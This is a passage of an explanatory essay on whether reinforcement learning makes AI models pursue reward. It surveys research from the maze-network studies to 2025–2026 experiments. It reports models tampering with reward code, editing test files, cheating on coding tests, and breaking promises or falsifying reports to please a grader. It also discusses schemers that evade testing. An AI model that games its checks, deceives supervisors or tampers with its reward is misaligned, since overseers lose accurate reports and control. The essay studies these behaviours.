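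Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the network's choice depended on the layout. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to walk.

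That result is hard to explain if the agent weighs a fixed value for the cheese against a fixed value for the corner, discounted for delay. Such an agent should care about the length of the route, so cheese just behind a wall should attract it no more than distant cheese that takes equally long to reach. The network behaved more as if seeing cheese nearby activated a drive for cheese, as shard theory describes.

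The team's earlier write-up of March 2023, a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that the team had predicted the straight-line effect by reasoning from shard theory, and that testing for it was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began. That version used 10,000 mazes and four distances, and its statistical model was right 83.3% of the time, against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". The fourth distance was from the fork to the top-right corner. The team expected the network to be less interested in cheese when this distance was large, since it had always found cheese near that corner. With the other distances held fixed, the network was more interested, and the team wrote that it was confused by this.

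The straight-line effect is the best candidate for the experimentally verified insight that Turner had challenged himself to produce, but it doesn't clearly come from shard theory. One of the readers who answered the questionnaire also predicted that straight-line distance would matter more than walking distance, because the network is convolutional. Such a network processes an image in small neighbouring patches, which makes "go to the cheese when it is near" easy to learn. The reader had talked to the team a little about its results, so the prediction wasn't entirely blind. The result doesn't test "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which predicted mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems.

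Mini and colleagues learned more by looking inside the network. Halfway through it there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%.

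They could also redirect the mouse. Raising a single number, out of 32,768, to 5.5 often made it ignore the real cheese and head for the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and the average measure of how readily the mouse went to the chosen place rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. Some places in the maze remained hard to steer the mouse to. Readers had disagreed about whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least three quarters of mazes. One had put the chance that this was impossible at 75%, and another at 7%.

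This is some evidence for the optimistic inference, since the researchers found part of a learned goal and changed it without retraining. But it covers only one goal in a small network, and they found the channels by looking at them, without any theory of how rewards had produced them. The test in the table's first row also doesn't work on this network, because its only input is a picture of the maze, in which nothing represents reward apart from the cheese.

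The March post described a simpler technique. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference in activations while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. At the start of the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that this kind of subtraction could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after some other subtractions had failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later because of new results and related work.

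## 2025 and 2026: language models that already know what reward is

A language model begins reinforcement learning with far more information about reward than the maze network could ever have. During *pretraining*, an earlier stage, it learns to predict a huge quantity of human writing, including explanations of reinforcement learning, reports of programs that cheat on their tests, and arguments about whether an AI would seize its reward button. By the time engineers first reward it, it can already produce a thought such as "the grader will probably run these tests".

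How often a model thinks about the grader affects how much training can strengthen that habit. If a policy does one of two things, and does the first with probability p, REINFORCE pushes it towards the first by an average of p × (1 − p) × the difference in reward between them. Suppose that thinking about the grader leads to slightly better scores. If a model does this in half its answers, the push is 0.25 times the difference in reward. If it does so in one answer out of a hundred, the push is about 0.01 times the difference, and if it never does so, there is no push.

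The trash robot in Turner's 2022 essay was in the last position, because it had no concept of reward until long after it had learned to like putting trash away. A language model may be in either of the other two. In the door example, this is the difference between a lamp whose weight starts at 0 and one whose weight starts at 3. Pretraining doesn't by itself make a model want reward, any more than reading about diamonds makes it want diamonds, but it removes an obstacle Turner had relied on.

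### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner acknowledged in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he hadn't analysed pretrained models. He returned to the question in December 2025 because people kept asking him whether cheating by language models showed that reward was the optimization target after all.

He withdrew his 2022 argument that a desire for reward could become a system's main goal only if it formed early, and that a system early in its training wouldn't know what reward was. He still thinks this describes people, who come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. It doesn't describe a language model, and he said he had missed this because he didn't yet understand such models well. He was most comfortable then thinking about robots and buttons, as in the diamond story.

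Turner gave three reasons for now considering reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022. First, language models are trained on many statements that clever AIs try to get reward. A model that regards itself as a clever AI may then behave that way, which Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Second, giving a language model priorities has turned out to be much easier than he expected, so he thinks engineers could make one prioritize reward by telling or training it to. Third, a model that already thinks about reward because of its pretraining can have those thoughts reinforced.

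Unlike the others, the second reason concerns what engineers could do on purpose, and few engineers want a model that puts reward first. The first and third could apply to ordinary training. The third applies the 2022 essay's own account of reinforcement, and it is the beginning of what Turner asked for that year, a step-by-step story that ends in a reward optimizer.

Turner kept the definitional and type claims unchanged. He also kept the empirical claim, arguing that people were confusing two things under the name "reward hacking". A 2016 paper on AI safety had defined that term to cover both *reward optimization*, in which an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number, and specification gaming, such as hardcoding test answers. Turner says people have observed "basically pure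 specification gaming" in language models, which his essay made no prediction about.

This is a fair reading of what he wrote. The 2022 essay is about the reward signal, and he points out that when Wentworth objected that the diamond AI would exploit its labellers' mistakes, he didn't cite the essay in reply, although he cited it constantly elsewhere. But he also says that even he nearly accepted the other reading, and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong. (He blamed the word "reward" for the confusion.)

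He is less convincing when he says that the observed cases are pure specification gaming, because he also says that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took an action. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", he says it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking that it learned from texts about AI, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting reward for itself. If we can't tell which of these is true from the model's own words, we can't tell from a hardcoded test answer either, so some of the cases he classes as specification gaming may have been reward optimization.

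### Two predictions

Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. He wrote that a credible published result about a trained system that meets three conditions would prove him wrong.

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, the system chooses the reward over 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
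- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximize reward or from training on examples of maximizing it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or stored values, or by deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

Second, he predicts that even if such a result appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone caused it. Showing this would require replicating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, reliably removing the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning.

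The first condition is the 2022 definition of a reward optimizer with a threshold added. The third goes beyond that definition, which concerned only choices. An agent that always gave the answer its grader would reward, at the expense of the task, but never tampered with or deceived anything would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition and wouldn't count against the 2025 prediction. Christiano's argument about imperfect graders predicts mainly agents of this kind. So Turner's prediction could hold on its stated terms even if Christiano was right about what selection favours.

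The first condition has another problem. A model that wants high scores and recognises the choice as a test may choose the task because it expects that to please the testers. The reverse error is also possible, since a model may take the reward because it thinks the testers want it to.

### Rewriting the reward function

Turner's main evidence for the empirical claim is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, first through flattery and then in more serious ways. Afterwards, they gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never practised doing. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he says is what he had predicted.

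That is about one trial in 4,100. Even if the count were ten times higher, the rate would be under a quarter of a percent, so the result favours Turner's view over the expectation that a system trained on gameable tasks would seize its reward signal whenever it could. Turner concedes that the result provides little evidence about agents that seek reward by less drastic means.

It also doesn't show what would happen if training continued. The two-weight agent from the discussion of Christiano can stand in for the model. Suppose it tampers once in 4,100 trials at first, and earns a reward of 1 for tampering and 0 otherwise. After its first success it tampers about once in 560 trials, after its second about once in 77, and after its fifth 68% of the time. This takes about 4,800 trials, most of them before the first success. A low rate in a test is therefore reassuring mainly if the model never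 gets the opportunity to tamper during training, and Turner's original advice was to prevent that by keeping the button out of reach.

Another result of the experiment favours the reinforcement view. Training on the easier tasks made the model more likely to game the harder ones. Selection for high scores on the flattery task doesn't by itself explain gaming on code, since an agent that only flattered would have scored just as well. The rewards seem to have strengthened something more general than the trick that earned them.

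### Same outcome, different reasons

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025), a second experiment that Turner co-authored, separated the outcome from the reasoning that led to it. The team gave a language model coding problems along with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every solution that cheated and trained the model on the rest, with the instruction removed. Although every training example was therefore correct, the model cheated more often after training than before.

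The team's explanation is that the honest solutions still came with reasoning about cheating. A model might consider hardcoding an answer, decide against it and write proper code. Training on the whole text then strengthened the habit of considering hardcoding. Similarly, in the door example, a rewarded choice raised the lamp's weight whenever the lamp was lit, although the agent would have earned the same reward for picking that door with the lamp off.

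This is the clearest result in favour of thinking about updates, because selection by outcome gives no reason to expect it. The team trained on a fixed set of filtered examples with no reward function running, so it isn't strictly a test of reinforcement learning. But a reward function that checked only the final code would also have approved all of those examples. Turner later suggested a similar way to build a reward optimizer on purpose. Engineers would tell a model to work for the sake of its reward score while it generates its answers, then perhaps leave that instruction out of the training text.

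Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) moved the question into the company's real training environments. MacDiarmid and his colleagues first taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of those tasks. It learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and reasoning about malicious goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly in tasks where it acted with tools.

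They prevented much of this with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats and still gets rewarded for it, but the cheating no longer spreads to other kinds of misconduct. A plausible reason is that a model that cheats against its instructions is also practising disobedience, and the reward strengthens both.

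The same reward for the same action thus produced different models, depending on what the action meant to the model when it acted. The 2019 framework of Hubinger and colleagues can accommodate this, since it allows many goals to fit the same training data, but they couldn't have used it to work out which instruction to write. Turner's picture of reward as a chisel at least suggests looking at the instruction. The experiment gives evidence both for and against the optimistic inference. The gap between the reward and what the model learned was harmful without the reframing, but with it engineers steered the outcome without correcting the reward function, much as Mikulik had imagined when he called rewards levers. Later work found that inoculated models can still generalize badly.

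### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments shows whether a model is acting to get its grader's approval. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what the model believed about its grader. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

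The researchers wrote two large collections of false documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, each describing an imaginary world. In one, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers Python code that builds lists in a single expression (a *list comprehension*), while users prefer an explicit loop. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, using about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per copy, and then gave both copies ordinary programming problems. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how an AI behaved, so that the model couldn't imitate an example.

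For a feature f, such as using comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

where R is the fraction of answers that contain f. A model that ignores both parties scores 0. A model that follows the grader scores above 0, and one that follows the other party scores below 0. The researchers mostly reported the difference in log-odds, a scale on which a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can still register a large change.

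They needed two opposed parties because an earlier version with only one party had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and given it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model that wants to help users may likewise guess that users want whatever the grader rewards. It will then follow the grader in order to help users, unless somebody tells it that users want the opposite.

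Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. With the grader copy, swapping the grader's preference with the users' moved the rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method also identified the leadership copy correctly, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers thought this copy had learned its preference badly, and noted that the original model already favoured the grader.

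They then examined four *checkpoints*, copies of a network saved at successive stages of training, from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. These checkpoints had received no safety training. For each one they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early checkpoints to the late ones, the average pull of the grader rose relative to that of users, the leadership and an invented European law. In pairs without the grader, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. So the later models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, and not just to any authority they had read about.

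The increase was large on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but small or uncertain on two of the other main sets. It comes from a single training run.

### Breaking a promise

A second set of documents, about honesty, describes two worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other these are reversed. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

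The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the world where the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time in the world where the grader wanted honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Changing the grader's supposed preference from honesty to finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

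The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that wants results didn't cause most of the lying. The 9% is more surprising, because a model that usually broke its promises mostly kept them once it believed that the grader cared. A developer who tested that model under a grader known to reward honesty might well have concluded that it was honest.

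This favours Christiano's side of the dispute about the empirical claim. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed its grader would reward, and this dependence grew during reinforcement learning. The result also fits Turner's revised view, in which pretraining supplies the idea of a grader and rewards strengthen it, but it fits poorly with his 2022 expectation that values about reward would be secondary and relatively weak.

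These results call for caution because the copies tested had undergone extra training on millions of words of fiction, which may have changed more than their beliefs. The copies also didn't always remember what they had read. In one published transcript, the model recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones, so it follows the grader without facing a conflict. In another, the model remembers both preferences, reasons about which side is scoring it, makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking. They also warn that the method took a lot of adjustment, so a finding of no effect in another model might only mean that the documents were poorly written.

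Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided an independent check with two models it had trained with reinforcement learning to pass unit tests. Nobody supervised how the models passed, and both learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the grader's average pull rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited its tests. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

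The false documents never mentioned editing test files. If the training had strengthened only that trick, there would be no reason to expect the model to change its coding style when it read about a grader's taste. So specification gaming and seeking a grader's approval may be separate in principle, as Turner says, but training may still strengthen both together.

### How far the results meet Turner's conditions

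The promise experiment comes closer to meeting Turner's first condition than its description in the paper suggests. In the world where the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint can either finish the task and lose the reward, or keep its word and earn the reward but leave the task unfinished. It chose the reward over the task 91% of the time, well above Turner's 70%.

But the early checkpoint made the same choice 76% of the time, and its behaviour depended much less on the grader. The researchers suspect that documents discussing honesty at length make any model more honest, so only part of the 91% can come from wanting the grader's approval. Turner also asked for a variety of tasks, and these results come from two honesty tests.

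The second condition is closer to being met, since the training was OpenAI's own and wasn't intended to produce this. The third isn't met. The o3 copies deceived the supervisor but didn't try to alter or deceive the process that assigned their reward. Redwood's models did tamper with the files that determined their scores, but nobody offered them a clear choice between reward and task. One hand-picked published example does show an o3 checkpoint that is asked for an odd number, sees a note saying that its grader rewards even ones, and decides to follow the grader. None of these results settles either prediction.

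They also can't show what the models value for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model may value approval as an end or as a means, for instance to avoid further modification. Turner's 2022 claim was about what agents "intrinsically and primarily" value. The deceptive robot in the 3×3 grid also did whatever its training rewarded, even though it wanted to reach a different corner.

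Asking the model directly is no easier. When the researchers stated the parties' preferences in the prompt, some models treated the conflict as a test. One said it should side with users because graders would reward that. If it gave its reasons sincerely, it was seeking reward even though it passed a test meant to detect reward-seeking.

Evidence from inside the networks avoids part of this problem. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. So the representation was helping the model score well, and policy gradients strengthen representations that do so. As with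 the cheese channels in the maze network, this shows that a representation affects behaviour, but not that the model values what the representation stands for.

Cheating in evaluations is even harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A model might do this because it values a high score, because the instructions were unclear and the tests would reveal what counted as success, or because training had made it a habit to look. Its actions would be the same in each case.

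### A model of what gets selected

By late 2025, several researchers had begun to ask which motives training favours, without assuming that reward was either the target or irrelevant. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from Turner's example of a trash-grabbing habit that rewards strengthen. They call any such part of the network a *cognitive pattern* and predict that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result.

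In the simplest version, three kinds of motive do equally well. A *reward-seeker* does well because reward determines the updates. A *schemer*, which here means an AI with a long-run goal such as making paperclips, does well because it has to survive training to achieve that goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrow motives that together produce the best behaviour in every training task. Shard theory predicts something like a kludge, but doesn't expect the collection to be optimal. The motives that developers intend usually do slightly worse than all three, because real graders make mistakes and an honest agent doesn't exploit them.

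One of their examples clarifies the dispute about wireheading. Suppose an agent wants the reward number stored in a log file to be high. If it edits the file after training has already used the true number, no update strengthens the habit. If it can raise the number only by passing the tests, training strengthens the same desire every time. So training strengthens a desire for the literal number only while the agent can't edit it, but strengthens a desire for whatever determines the updates in both cases. Turner's 2022 essay had treated the stored number and whatever determines the updates as one thing, the reward signal.

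Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect general motives to beat a kludge. When a model meets a new kind of task, its narrow habits don't yet help, but a general motive such as seeking reward already leads to the right action and so is reinforced. The general motive is like the lamp in the example with ten kinds of task, which gained ten times the weight of any single object because it was useful in all of them. They add that this advantage may not matter if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward function, since a few narrow motives could then cover everything.

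In their account, selection is like the evidence in a Bayesian calculation and has to be combined with a prior, meaning how likely each motive was before selection acted on it. Pretraining is a large part of that prior, and they think many current models don't learn certain kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning because the models never try them. Simplicity might favour reward-seekers and schemers over kludges, while a need for quick thinking might favour kludges.

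Developers also select among models through testing. They can truthfully tell a model that it will get high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept, even though it knows that developers will then train it out of this behavior. A schemer may decline so that it isn't detected. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that such tests select against plain reward-seekers and may leave schemers in place. The tests would also bias any search for the agent in Turner's prediction, since a company that found one might retrain it before release.

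The behavioural selection model partly combines Turner's view with the older one. It takes his vocabulary and gives an important place to the habits that a network starts with, but its selection half works like the 2019 paper, by asking how well each candidate would score. The behavioural selection paper says its model "isn't going to be very helpful" if training "chisels" habits into a network step by step, with each step depending heavily on the last, and it considers that somewhat plausible. Its example is a network that is caught cheating early, stops, and never discovers a subtler version of the same trick that would have gone unnoticed. Turner and Byrnes made this point in reply to Christiano, and the behavioural selection model sets it aside as a complication.

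### Motives close to reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that people who find reward-seekers plausible should find some related motives about as plausible. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the present episode. Another agent might want each of its individual actions to be reinforced, and a third might want to be deployed, whatever its reward. All these goals are simple, and agents that hold them perform well throughout training. None requires the extra reasoning of a schemer, which must work out that behaving well now will help it achieve a later goal, such as making paperclips.

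*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (March 2026) distinguishes an agent that maximizes reward in its current episode from one that cares about reward for every model that shares its weights. The second agent could have a reason to give up reward now so that later copies get more, which makes it resemble a schemer even though it still wants only reward. Turner's forced choice between reward and the task might misclassify this agent, because it could pick the task for strategic reasons.

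A commenter on the essay questioned whether any of these goals would form. If wanting to do well on evaluations amounts only to the thought "I should do well on evaluations", it gives a model very little of what it needs to do well, because the model still has to learn to write the code. If that is as hard for a fitness-seeker as for any other model, there is no special reason to expect training to produce fitness-seekers. This is a good objection to arguments from simplicity. The evidence on graders partly answers it, since a model that can work out what a particular grader checks gains something it can use in many tasks.

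By May 2026, Redwood Research thought the misbehaviour of current models was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such systems as notably safer than schemers in many ways but still worth substantial concern.

### Diversity of training

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) comes closer to merging the two ideas, because it follows training updates over time instead of comparing finished agents. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and whichever kind earns more reward becomes more common. Training on one task can also spread the habit of thinking about reward, or skill at the task, to other tasks.

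As a simplified case, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 50% of the others. Each round of training raises the log-odds of such reasoning by the difference in success rates, which starts at 0.1. The model also gets better at the task without reasoning about the grader, so the difference halves every ten rounds. By the time the difference is negligible, the model reasons about its grader in only about 4% of attempts.

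Suppose the model trains on ten such tasks, and 30% of each increase in the habit carries over to every other task. The habit then grows 3.7 times as fast, while the ordinary skills improve no faster than before, and it ends up in about 72% of attempts. If the ordinary skills carried over equally well, the habit's advantage would disappear 3.7 times as fast, and the habit would end up in about 5% of attempts. Training on varied tasks therefore favours reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader transfers between tasks better than the competing skills do.

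The essay proposes a scaling law based on simulations of a richer version. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before it becomes dominant, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The law combines Turner's concern with starting points and Christiano's concern with reward in one calculation, where enough of either can outweigh the other. Turner expressed the same idea informally in 2022, when he remarked that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once.

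The calculation is speculative, because nobody has yet measured the quantities in it. The essay calls its assumptions "possibly unrealistic". For instance, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that is also thinking about its grader. It recommends building small language models in which researchers can set the advantage of reward-seeking, to test the equations. The o3 results agree with the calculation's general direction, since the grader's influence on the model grew during training, but that run didn't vary the diversity of the tasks.

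One commenter objected that skills take effort to learn, so a motive that depends on first having each local skill might never be worth adding. Another asked whether the essay was distinguishing an AI that seizes its own reward signal from one that forces its owner to exercise because its reward depends on the owner's heart rate. The author answered that the essay distinguished only whether a model thinks about how it is graded, and that a model that does so could still behave exactly as intended. On that definition, a reward-seeker need not want the reward signal, so a scaling law for reward-seeking wouldn't by itself be a scaling law for Turner's reward optimizers.

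*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, puts more weight on the beginning of training. It describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try first receive most of the reinforcement, so its final solution can depend on them. If this holds in large training runs, developers might do better to work on a model's habits before reinforcement learning begins than to keep refining the rewards. That is close to what Turner recommended, though his example was a robot's first interests rather than a pretrained model.

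All of these theories describe how training acts on a model's motives, but leave out what the model might conclude by thinking about those motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) calls this the most important omission. Turner's argument that a robot would keep the reward button from changing its love of clean floors depended on the robot reflecting on its own motives. The late o3 checkpoints already reason at length about who is grading them, and a theory based only on reinforced habits can't predict whether such reasoning will preserve or replace those habits.
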